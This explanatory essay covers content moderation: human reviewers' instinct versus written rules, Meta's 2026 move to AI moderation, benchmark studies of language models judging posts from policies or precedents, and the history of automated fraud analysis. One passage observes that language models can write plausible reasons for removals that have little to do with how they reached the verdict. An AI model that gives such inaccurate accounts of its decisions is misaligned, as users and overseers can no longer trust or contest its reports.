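Content moderators decide which posts a website should remove. According to *Inside content moderation* (2025), by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, a post that causes no trouble in one country may break the law or offend social norms in another. Facebook at first relied on its moderators' instincts and later on detailed rules. In 2026 its parent company, Meta, was handing much of the work to AI.

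### When moderators went by their gut

Charlotte Willner, who moderated content at Facebook in about 2008, recalled that most of the training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". When Dave Willner joined the team in 2009, Facebook had no public rules, only about a page of internal ones. These listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, but didn't explain why.

There are no figures for how accurate these moderators were, but they had the advantage of being similar to the users. Most of them were recent college graduates in California, and most users were American college students, so a post that made a moderator uncomfortable would probably make many users uncomfortable too. The moderators had what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, because they belonged to the group whose posts they judged.

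Instinct was less useful when a moderator didn't know the background to a post. In 2007, Nicole Wong, a lawyer who handled such decisions for YouTube, removed an untitled violent video. It showed an Egyptian protester being beaten, and Wong put it back after learning that it was important evidence of a human rights abuse. YouTube then made another exception to its ban on violence.

Facebook lost its advantage as it gained users around the world, opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and began working with an outside firm in Hyderabad, India, in 2010. Moderators there received a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, wrong decisions rose sharply. Jud Hoffman, who managed Facebook's global policy, said the team was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

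The moderators in Hyderabad were following their instructions, but their instincts came from a different culture, and Facebook counted their decisions as wrong when they departed from its own, largely American, norms. Facebook could have adopted regional rules, but users from different countries meet in the same discussions. Dave Willner gave the example of a Greek user who insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user who reports the post. Facebook would have had to choose which country's rules applied.

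Willner didn't think a shared background was enough either. If you told forty college students to delete all racist speech, Willner said, they would disagree about what was racist.

### Writing the judgement down

Legal theorists distinguish standards, such as "don't drive too fast", from rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard can fit each case closely, but people have to agree on what it means, whereas a rule is easier to apply but sometimes gives a silly result. Facebook moved from standards to rules so that a post would get the same verdict whoever reviewed it. Willner wrote most of the first full rulebook in 2009. It was about 15,000 words long and later grew to more than eighty pages.

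Willner called this a form of technical writing. Moderators can't follow a rule to delete photos of "ugly clothes", but they can follow one to delete photos of "orange hats". The second rule is less accurate, because it misses ugly clothes that aren't hats and removes orange hats that aren't ugly.

Facebook's test for threats was more sophisticated. Moderators looked for a time, a place, a method and a target, and treated a threat as credible if it had three of the four. A threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party has a method, a target and a place, so moderators had to pass it to a supervisor. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve has a time, a target and arguably a method, but the rulebook gave it as an example of a threat that was not credible. The rulebook's writers needed a further condition, that the threat be possible to carry out. This condition is easy to leave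 out of a rule, probably because it is so obvious.

The rulebook also relied on examples. A moderator at an outsourcing firm leaked two versions in 2012. One introduced a new policy on sexual language with 13 sample posts, and the other had a page of pictures that did or didn't break the rules. This fits Young's finding that familiar examples help novices apply a written rule. But when Facebook officially published its guidelines in April 2018, it left out the kind of examples that had taught moderators what the rules meant.

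To check consistency, Facebook often gave the same post to several front-line moderators and sent it to a supervisor if they disagreed. Supervisors also rechecked random samples. These checks measured how often moderators agreed with each other and with their supervisors, but couldn't show whether a community would have agreed with the verdict.

Sasha Rosse, who helped train the Hyderabad team, wanted instructions clear enough for someone who had never seen anything outside a village in the Amazon. Yet Rosse also said that it all came down to training, which can align people's judgement in ways that written instructions alone may not. Dan Kahan, a law professor, and colleagues gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public legal problems that contained politically charged but irrelevant details. The judges largely agreed with one another whatever their politics, and the lawyers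 did so to a lesser degree. The students and the public tended to decide in line with their political views. Facebook introduced rules and intensive training together, so its experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What the rules left to the reviewer

Some decisions were hard to turn into rules. The most notorious racial slur in American English could be an attack or a greeting, depending on who wrote it and to whom. Hoffman said that Facebook couldn't simply ban the word, because that would have been insensitive to Black Americans, but it also couldn't allow people to use it as hate speech.

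Bullying was hard to moderate for a different reason. It usually involves a difference in power and a history between two people, and a moderator can't see either in a reported post. Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that some people abused this rule. A classmate might have known immediately whether two teenagers in Ohio were friends, but a moderator in Hyderabad couldn't have known by instinct. So a lack of information explains part of what looks like a limit of written rules.

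*Commercial Content Moderation* (Roberts, 2016) describes the work from the moderators' side, drawing partly on interviews at a large Silicon Valley company it calls MegaTech. Moderators often judge posts for a country or an audience that isn't theirs, so they have to set aside their own values and imagine what that audience would accept. Those who review posts from abroad must learn another culture's racist and misogynist language well enough to recognise it. Reviewing hate speech also takes time, because a moderator may have to watch a long video to work out what its maker intended.

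During the week, MegaTech's moderators could send videos to a policy team of four or five people and question the official answer. One moderator, whom Roberts calls Max Breen, said that some of these videos were sent with a note that the content "doesn't fall under a policy specifically" but shouldn't be on the site. The two teams then discussed policy in a weekly meeting, so a moderator's unexplained objection could lead to a new rule.

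Breen repeatedly argued that blackface, in which white performers make themselves up as Black people, should count as hate speech by default. The policy team listened but never changed the policy. Roberts thinks the company was worried about losing users if it seemed too restrictive. The company could easily have written Breen's view into the rules in one sentence, but left it out because it disagreed.

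Written rules also help users evade moderation. Breen said that MegaTech kept its detailed policies secret because users would otherwise find ways around them. Once moderators begin to remove a word, people who want to keep using it can switch to another word, an emoji or a deliberate misspelling. The first reviewer to notice the replacement has to do so without a rule that covers it.

Moderation is a poor fit for Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Some cues change quickly, and reviewers may hear from a supervisor that a verdict was wrong but seldom learn how the post affected the people who read it. They typically judge hundreds of posts a day, spending a few seconds on each. Their advantage over the rulebook comes mostly from knowing the language and the place.

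### The replacement of reviewers in 2026

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and depend less on outside firms, which employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these firms. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta had thousands of contract reviewers worldwide and did not say how many would lose their work.

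Meta promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still decide the most serious matters, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta wrote that the systems could adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words, emoji meanings and slang, all of which the rules had left to reviewers. It said they could do so in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

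heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that by June, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had replaced half of all requests for human review. For certain types of content, Meta planned to give them 90% of moderation tasks by the end of the year, though this doesn't mean it would dismiss 90% of its moderators. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. They told the newspaper that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too few measures of how well they worked, which Meta denied.

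Meta was cutting its own staff at the same time. APC, a digital rights group, writes in its commentary *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the 8,000 redundancies Meta announced in May included people on the integrity teams that deal with abuse. Meta had also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents achieved less than it had hoped. That plan covered the whole company, so its failure is weak evidence of how well AI moderates posts.

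On 25 November, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who called the result a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. The AI had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts it should have left alone. Users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, then learned that the teams no longer existed.

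These views come from a few anonymous employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and they don't show how common the errors are. But the disbanded teams matter even if the AI is accurate. A moderator who spots a new code word needs someone to report it to, as Breen had at MegaTech. According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. Those decisions can teach a model what an insult meant at the time. The model may well pick up a newer meaning from other text, but someone still has to decide whether that meaning breaks the rules.

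TikTok has taken a similar course. In 2025 it put several hundred moderation and safety jobs in London at risk as it expanded automated moderation and moved some of the work to other European offices and outside firms. It said automation already removed more than 85% of the posts taken down for breaking its rules.

There is also a humane argument for automation, because moderators spend their shifts looking at violence and abuse. King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) describes how moderators on a British healthcare feedback site have to manage their distress while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content, which few moderators would want to keep doing, among the jobs that suit machines better.

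### What Meta's figures measure

Meta told the Guardian, in a statement Harrison Dupré quotes, that in "the latest tests" its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more real violations. The June coverage had the same figures, so they may not reflect the months in which Meta replaced more of its reviewers.

If the figures are right, the AI did better on both counts. Simply removing more posts wouldn't explain this, because it would have caught more violations but also led to more mistakes. Both figures are relative to human reviewers, but Meta's statement doesn't include the reviewers' own scores. The invented examples below assume that "mistakes" means wrongful removals and that there are 1,000 real violations to find.

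| | Strong reviewers | AI compared with them | Weak reviewers | AI compared with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 700 | 770 | 300 | 330 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 300 | 261 |
| Recall | 70% | 77% | 30% | 33% |
| Precision | 88% | 90% | 50% | 56% |

Meta could truthfully make the same statement in both cases. In the right-hand case, its AI would miss two-thirds of violations, and almost half of its removals would be wrong.

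The figures are also averages. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on English posts and ten on posts in other languages. An AI that makes 72 mistakes on the English posts and 15 on the others makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 50% more outside English. So Meta's figures could be correct even if its employees are right about other languages. Separate results for each language would show whether they are.

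An average can also hide differences between types of violation. The successes in Meta's March announcement mostly concern fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation. The company reported that its AI found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that it caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The AI also stopped the theft of an account after connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person reviewing the account might have thought each change harmless. Kahneman and Klein would expect a machine to be good at combining weak cues like these.

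Whether someone has stolen an account is also a matter of fact that the owner can confirm. None of the March figures concern questions such as whether a remark is banter. In 2025, Meta itself made a narrower claim, that it was seeing language models outperform humans in "select policy areas", as quoted by WYSU (2025), an American public radio station.

If Meta's policy staff decided which removals were mistakes, the test measured agreement with them, much as the supervisors' checks once did. A model trained on earlier rulings would have an advantage on such a test and would share any blind spots in those rulings. The comparison also depends on which humans took part. A model can more easily outperform a contractor who has a few seconds for each post than an experienced reviewer who grew up with the dialect.

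A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors either. If the 13% is a reduction in errors per decision and the AI makes twice as many decisions as people did, the number of errors rises by 74%.

No moderation system can avoid all mistakes, so Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that at this scale we should ask what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error we prefer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made such a choice in January 2025. He said that Meta would require a higher level of confidence before its filters removed a post, so it would catch less harmful material but take down fewer innocent people's posts (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*). The right balance may vary by place. APC warns that weaker moderation is a matter of public safety in South Asia, where Meta's past failures have let online abuse turn quickly into persecution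 offline.

### The user's right to a reason

Even an excellent moderator's gut verdict may be unfair to the person who wrote the post. Without a reason, people don't know what to change or how to argue that the decision was wrong, and nobody can easily tell a skilled judgement from a prejudice. In 1964 Potter Stewart, a US Supreme Court justice, admitted that he couldn't define obscenity and added, "I know it when I see it." That gave publishers little guidance. Nine years later the Court adopted a three-part test for obscenity.

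Facebook used to give its users little more explanation than Stewart did. In about 2017, when it removed a post, it told the user that the post didn't follow the Community Standards and advised them to read the standards. Users could appeal the removal of a whole profile or page, but not of a single post.

European law now demands more. Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to include:

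- what the platform has done, and where relevant for how long and in which countries;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
- whether it used automated means to find the post or to decide;
- the law or the term of service in question, and why the post breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

A moderator who removes a post on instinct has to find a rule to justify it afterwards. Suppose somebody posts a photo of a shopkeeper's house in a town's Facebook group, with the words "Someone should take Dana some lilies." A local moderator removes it within seconds, because a similar post appeared last year shortly before an arson attack. Under Facebook's old test for threats, the post doesn't count as a credible threat, because it has a target and a place but no time or method. But Dana, the shopkeeper, is a private individual and has reported the post, so the bullying rule fits,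 and the moderator cites bullying in the notice.

The author complains that lilies are a present. A second reviewer, who has never heard of the arson, checks the post against the rule on bullying, sees an offer of flowers and restores it. The first moderator was right to remove the post, but mostly for reasons other than the rule cited in the notice. A better notice would have explained that people in the town had used the phrase as a threat before the arson. The moderator could have written that just by remembering the earlier case, without stating a general rule about threats.

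That may not always be possible. Like Young's novices, a moderator may sincerely give a reason that fits the post and still be mistaken about what prompted the decision. Language models can easily write a plausible reason for every removal, but that reason might also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

The duty is still useful, because a moderator in Hyderabad who wanted to delete a picture of a kiss would have looked for a rule against kissing and not found one. It also means that a platform can't properly remove a post that broke no policy, even if Breen's colleagues thought it harmful. That seems fair to users, who couldn't have known about a rule that didn't exist. A moderator with a gut feeling about such a post would do better to send it to someone who can look for a ground for removal or propose a new policy than to delete it.

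Article 20 of the Act also requires online platforms, except the smallest, to let users contest a removal free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. In the case of the lilies, those staff would need to include someone who knows about the arson or can find a record of it.

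## Moderation by machine: written rules compared with past decisions

A platform that moderates with language models, as Meta increasingly does, has to tell them what counts as a violation. It can give them its written policy or show them precedents, which are recorded past decisions that a reviewer consults when deciding a new case. If moderators know things that the policy's writers didn't manage to put into words, precedents should convey some of them.

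Moderation policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policies, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. A moderator with a few seconds for each post can't reread 26,000 words, but a language model can. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes putting the policy in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. In the older method, people apply the policy to thousands of posts and engineers train a model on their decisions.

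### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its users' posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them, such as "porn", "graphic-media", "rude" and "threat". Bluesky allows consensual adult content if it carries the right label, so a labeled post isn't necessarily removed. Software assigns the labels for sexual or violent images when a commercial image classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. Human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

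Majumdar and colleagues used this material to build ModerationBench, a test set of 4,000 posts. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each post needed a label, which they called "unsafe", and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (kappa = 0.81).

| Subset (1,000 posts each) | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
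| Moderated | From posts Bluesky had labelled, spread over nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations, such as newspapers and universities | 0% |

Models that worked from the written policy received Bluesky's label definitions, its community guidelines and detailed rules about what each label covers. Bluesky keeps its moderators' detailed rules private, so the researchers reconstructed them, mostly from the image classifier's documentation. Adding these rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, which brought it closer to the human rate.

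Models that worked from examples received only the short label definitions, ten past Bluesky decisions for each label, and ten safe posts. The researchers chose these examples in three ways:

- random examples, drawn by chance from the posts with each label;
- typical examples, the posts closest to the average of all posts with that label;
- nearest examples, the posts most similar to the one under review, chosen afresh each time.

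A typical example resembles the textbook picture of a disease, while a nearest example is like the earlier patient whom a dermatologist remembers.

### One false alarm apart

The researchers scored each model with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It reaches 1 only if a reviewer catches every failure and raises no false alarms, and is low if either precision or recall is low. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, did equally well with rules and with typical examples.

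| Subset | Gemini with written policy | Gemini with typical examples | Bluesky's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Moderated | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Near-moderated | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0 |

Two of Bluesky's scores follow from how the researchers chose the posts, because its system had labelled every moderated post and no near-moderated one. F1 can also be high without any skill, since anyone who flagged every post in the moderated subset would get the same 0.91.

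The random posts are the fairest test, but few of them were unsafe (the published scores are consistent with a total of 24). Gemini caught 16 of these with either the policy or the examples. It raised 13 false alarms with the policy and 14 with the examples, so a single post accounts for the difference between 0.60 and 0.59. Bluesky's system caught three unsafe posts and raised no false alarms. Because the sample is so small, Gemini's true recall could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. The policy and the examples also tied on the near-moderated subset, which has about 346 unsafe posts, and this makes the tie more believable.

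For some other models, examples and rules gave different results. When Gemma 4, which anyone can download, was given typical examples instead of the policy, the share of unsafe random posts it caught rose from 67% to 92%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. Alibaba's Qwen models did worse with examples than with rules.

This was also an odd test of what moderators know beyond the rules. The researchers who set the right answers were not professional moderators, and they deliberately followed Bluesky's definitions and a shared codebook instead of their intuition. That should favour a model given written criteria. The examples came from Bluesky's own decisions, and the researchers rejected about one in six of those, so the examples reflected a slightly different standard. Gemini still did as well with the examples as with the written criteria, which counts in the examples' favour.

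Majumdar and colleagues also showed each post without its thread or the pages it linked to. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much a moderator gains from knowing the community.

### Why the nearest examples did worst

The nearest examples did the most harm, although doctors in the dermatology experiments did best on new cases that looked like one they had already seen. Across ten models, the share of safe random posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with the nearest. Wrongful "rude" labels more than doubled, from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the nearest. Gemini was an exception and never flagged more than 6% of the random posts.

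Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched superficial words and images, and the choice of examples probably encouraged this. If somebody writes that their damn printer has died again, the model is given ten similar posts that Bluesky labelled rude, and more posts for each of the other unsafe labels. It is also given ten safe posts, all from organisations such as newspapers and government agencies. These are unlikely to show an ordinary user swearing harmlessly, which a human moderator sees every day. The exemplar model would make the same mistake if its only cases close to the new one were violations.

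The result is therefore weak evidence against judging posts by similar past cases. It suggests that a store of precedents needs acceptable posts that look like violations as well as actual violations. A platform that records only what it removed would lack the acceptable posts.

The downloadable models also couldn't process all the examples at once, so the researchers asked each model separately about sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged the post if any answer was "unsafe". If each question wrongly flagged 5% of safe posts, and the errors were independent, the three together would flag 14%. The researchers used separate questions for all three kinds of example, so this may explain why these models flagged more posts with examples than with rules, but not why the nearest examples gave the worst results.

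### Precedents with both verdicts

In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text as input but return only a choice or a score. For each new case, they retrieved the five most similar past cases, whatever their verdict. On ModerationBench, with written descriptions in place of the images, these precedents raised Jev's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79 and its AUC for ranking unsafe posts above safe ones from 0.89 to 0.94.

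So similar past cases can help on the posts where they had seemed to do harm, but the two studies differ in other ways. Mazzoni and Failla took their precedents from the benchmark, so the verdicts on those precedents came from the same researchers who had set the correct answers. The posts most similar to a university's announcement may also be other organisations' announcements, all of them safe, which would make that part of the test easy.

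Their test on Facebook's hate-speech policy is more useful for comparing rules with cases. The model had to name which of 41 separate policies a sentence broke, or say that it broke none.

| What Jev received | Correct overall | Correct policy, among sentences that broke one |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 written policies | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Five precedents, with codes in place of policy names | 52.5% | 40.7% |
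| All written policies and five precedents | 51.6% | 54.3% |

In the middle row, Jev had no description of the policies, only past sentences marked with arbitrary codes, yet it did far better than with the full text. But its choice was easier, because it picked only from the policies that appeared among its five precedents. The last row is a fairer comparison with the first, since Jev chose from all 41 policies in both. Precedents nearly doubled its success at finding the right one. The past decisions evidently contained information that Jev could not get from the text about how to apply the policies.

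Precedents helped less on Reddit, where each community has its own rules. In a test on comments from many communities, Jev was right 48.4% of the time with the rules alone and 53.6% with precedents added. Half the comments broke no rule, so a model that always answered "no violation" would have scored 50%.

Precedents mostly changed how often Laya flagged posts. On a set of English tweets, its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9% and its AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. On another set of posts, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, while its F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.59. When offensive posts are common, a model can raise its F1 just by flagging more posts, so a platform that checked only F1 would have thought the precedents were working. Precedents did improve Laya's ranking on ModerationBench.

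A platform could also use precedents to decide which posts people should review. When Jev was given precedents, its reported confidence was at least 0.8 for 72% of the ModerationBench posts, and it got 94% of those right. It got only two-thirds of the others right, and the platform could send those others to moderators.

### The price of a hundred examples

Examples cost much more than rules in the Bluesky study. Judging all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 using the full written policy, $113 using typical examples and $494 using the nearest ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, it cost $63, $2,001 and $2,553. At Gemini's rates, a platform would pay about $10,000 to check a million posts against the policy and $123,000 to check them against their nearest precedents.

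The examples took a lot of computation because there were about a hundred for each post, many with images. Typical examples stay the same from post to post, so a computer can process them once and reuse the result, but the nearest examples change every time. Gemma 4 took just under a second per post with the policy and almost 15 seconds with the nearest examples.

Using five precedents should cost far less than using a hundred, and Jev improved with five. The cost advantage of rules would also be smaller at Meta, whose policy is nearly nine times as long as Bluesky's. But rules are easier to change. A platform can edit one sentence of its policy, whereas precedents from before the change would still support the old verdict until someone found and removed them.

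### When the policy supports both answers

Two models can apply the same policy and reach opposite verdicts. One Bluesky user wrote, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled the post a threat, citing the policy's rule against glorifying violence, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, citing the policy's rule that allows provocative political opinions.

Two of Majumdar and colleagues reviewed the cases where these models disagreed about moderated posts and judged which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their kappa was only 0.27. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers agreed about the better decision in 40% of cases. Disputed posts are bound to be harder than average, so this doesn't undermine the kappa of 0.81 for the whole benchmark. But it does mean that part of the remaining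 error may have no agreed correction, however well the rules are written.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship, are a harder test of written definitions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers compared the majority's view with the classifications from four general language models, four specialised moderation systems and an older toxicity filter.

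No system agreed reliably with the communities. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was negative, meaning worse than chance, for nearly every system on the slur against Black people. The communities judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the systems. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

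Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Some models' verdicts moved closer to the communities' judgements, but two models' verdicts moved further away. The explanations changed more consistently. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became prominent in explanations of reclaimed uses, while words the models had chosen unprompted, such as "affectionately", disappeared. "Reclamatory", also from the new prompt, even became the most distinctive term in explanations of why the slur against Black people was derogatory. A user given such an explanation for a removal would have little reason to think the definition had decided the case.

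When the researchers gave ShieldGemma, a specialised system, an added statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in its estimates of harm rather than to better judgement. That seems slightly too harsh, because the average estimate fell more for reclaimed uses (0.13) than for derogatory ones (0.06).

Part of the poor agreement also reflects missing information. The community members had been told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the original prompt for the models omitted this. The longer prompt included it along with definitions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were old by late 2026. The researchers did not give the models past judgements from each community, which would have tested whether precedents can convey what the definitions did not.

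### What a prompt leaves out

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a workshop paper by Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), argues against relying on prompts alone. One technical objection is that a platform's instructions rank below those of the company that built the model, so a moderation rule may not take effect if it conflicts with the company's own. Similarly, in the Bluesky study, Google's filters blocked 11.4% of requests about moderated posts in the tests that used examples, probably because the examples themselves were explicit.

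Small changes in a policy's wording or punctuation can also change verdicts. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 requests for music playlists using several versions of the same policy. A concise version and one with altered punctuation were almost equally accurate, at about 79%, but they produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. Newer models seem more consistent. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict on about 95% of posts whichever parts of the policy they received, although consistency is easier when nearly all the posts are safe.

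Neumann and colleagues worry more about the moderators. In self-governing communities, volunteers write the rules, argue about hard cases and revise the rules as norms change. If a model applies the rules, the volunteers stop practising and may lose the expertise they need to revise them. They may also start writing rules that the model can follow instead of the rules they want. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, partly because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision that a user contests. The paper reports no experiment, and the evidence for deskilling is no stronger in moderation than in colonoscopy.

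Moderation models may also need labelled examples to perform better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that read any policy a developer supplies, apply it to a piece of content and show their reasoning. Developers can revise the policy without retraining the models. But OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can perform better. Such a classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the labelled decisions.

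OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, had to apply several policies to the same item, it got all of them right for 46.3% of items. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, did so for 52.2%. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may have narrowed the gap with trained classifiers.

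A trained classifier, by contrast, learns one set of rules and may not adapt to another. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained for its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model Llama 4.

OpenAI combines the two methods. In some areas, small trained classifiers flag content, and Safety Reasoner checks it against the written policy. This saves money, although safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts, so its reading of the written rules also depends partly on past human decisions.

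## Fraud analysis: expert reviewers, rules and learned models

A card payment either came from someone entitled to use the card or it didn't, whereas moderators may never agree on whether a remark is banter. This should make fraud analysis easier to learn, test and automate than moderation. Companies have been trying to automate it since the 1980s, first by writing down what their experts knew and later by training models on past payments.

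### From an alert to a verdict

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer checked its orders in 2019. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments that scored under 500, about 82% of them, and rejected the 3% that scored above 617. Payments that scored from 500 to 617 went to human analysts, along with some outside that range that matched the retailer's own warning signs.

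The analyst sees the addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may do further research or contact the customer.

An alert supplies a score and some facts, but the analyst has to work out what the facts mean together. The retailer's analysts told the researchers that they tried to build a mental picture of each transaction. Suppose someone uses a new phone to order three children's coats in December, for delivery 300 miles from the billing address. The new device and the distance might both raise the score. An analyst who notices that the same card paid for toys sent to that address last December will probably think of a grandparent buying presents. If the order were for three identical laptops and the card had only been used for groceries, the distance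 would look much more suspicious.

A rule could cover earlier deliveries to the same address, but it would be much harder to list in advance every circumstance that makes an odd purchase innocent. The right decision also depends partly on what the company wants at the time. The analysts said managers often told them what to aim for, and how fast they were expected to work could change at busy times such as Black Friday.

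### Nine hundred hours of review

Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and that a filter catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of honest payments.

| | Payments | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 800 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,790 |

Only 7.4% of the alerts are actual fraud. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each takes about 900 hours, or 150 working days of six hours. If a better filter flagged only 0.1% of honest payments, there would be 1,799 alerts and reviewing them would take 150 hours.

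Even the weaker filter gives analysts good practice at recognising fraud. Each analyst reviews 72 alerts a day, about five of which are frauds, and so sees more than a thousand frauds in a working year. But analysts never see the 200 frauds that the filter missed, so they gain experience only of the kinds of fraud it already catches. An analyst who spent every day reviewing randomly chosen payments that the filter had passed would find only about one fraud every 14 weeks.

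### Rules taken from experienced authorizers

In the 1980s, American Express processed most charges entirely by computer. It referred the others to human authorizers, for example when a cardholder hadn't paid earlier bills or was spending unusually large amounts. To help them, the company built an expert system, the Authorizer's Assistant, from the knowledge of its experienced authorizers.

Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the program looked up the cardholder's past transactions and could suggest polite questions for the authorizer to ask by telephone. It then recommended whether to approve the charge. Another screen listed the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justified each one, so the authorizer could check the reasoning.

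In validation tests, the program decided 96.5% of transactions correctly, while human authorizers averaged 85%, so it made less than a quarter as many errors. The result is plausible, because the average authorizer was presumably less skilled than the experts who supplied the rules, and a program applies its rules consistently. But Kingston doesn't explain how the testers decided which answers were correct, so the test may have measured only agreement with those same experts. Kingston's sources also included someone at Inference, the company whose software American Express used to build the program.

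The program lacked common sense. It couldn't use clues in the name of a shop or restaurant, or make allowances for a cardholder whose wife had just had a premature baby in winter. A current language model could do both, but it would still have to judge whether the story about the baby was true, because a thief could tell the same one.

The Authorizer's Assistant decided on some charges by itself and passed the others, with advice, to an authorizer, according to *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992). The system was in use throughout the United States by November 1989. A few years later, *AI at AmEx*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that it did the work of 700 authorizers.

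Dzierzanowski and colleagues built a second program, the Credit Assistant, to help analysts review accounts for bad debt and fraud. It took 18 months, which they attribute to the time needed to set requirements and get all the company's American operations centres to agree. The company therefore had to settle on one way of doing the work, as well as do the usual work of codifying it. The developers also struggled to change the rules quickly because they had to follow the release schedule of the company's mainframe computers.

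*American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001) quotes a director at the company as saying that the original rules were still in use after 13 years. By then the core program had over 3,000 rules and the whole system about 35,000, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar's instructions for chick sexing took up only one page.

### Models trained on past payments

Instead of writing rules, developers can train a model on past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. HNC Software's Falcon, released in 1992, was an early commercial example. It used a neural network, a model with many internal weights that training adjusts until the model's scores fit the labels.

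A small group of banks pooled their data to train Falcon, according to Machine Learning Times. The model could therefore learn from frauds at several banks, including cases that an analyst at any one of them could not have seen.

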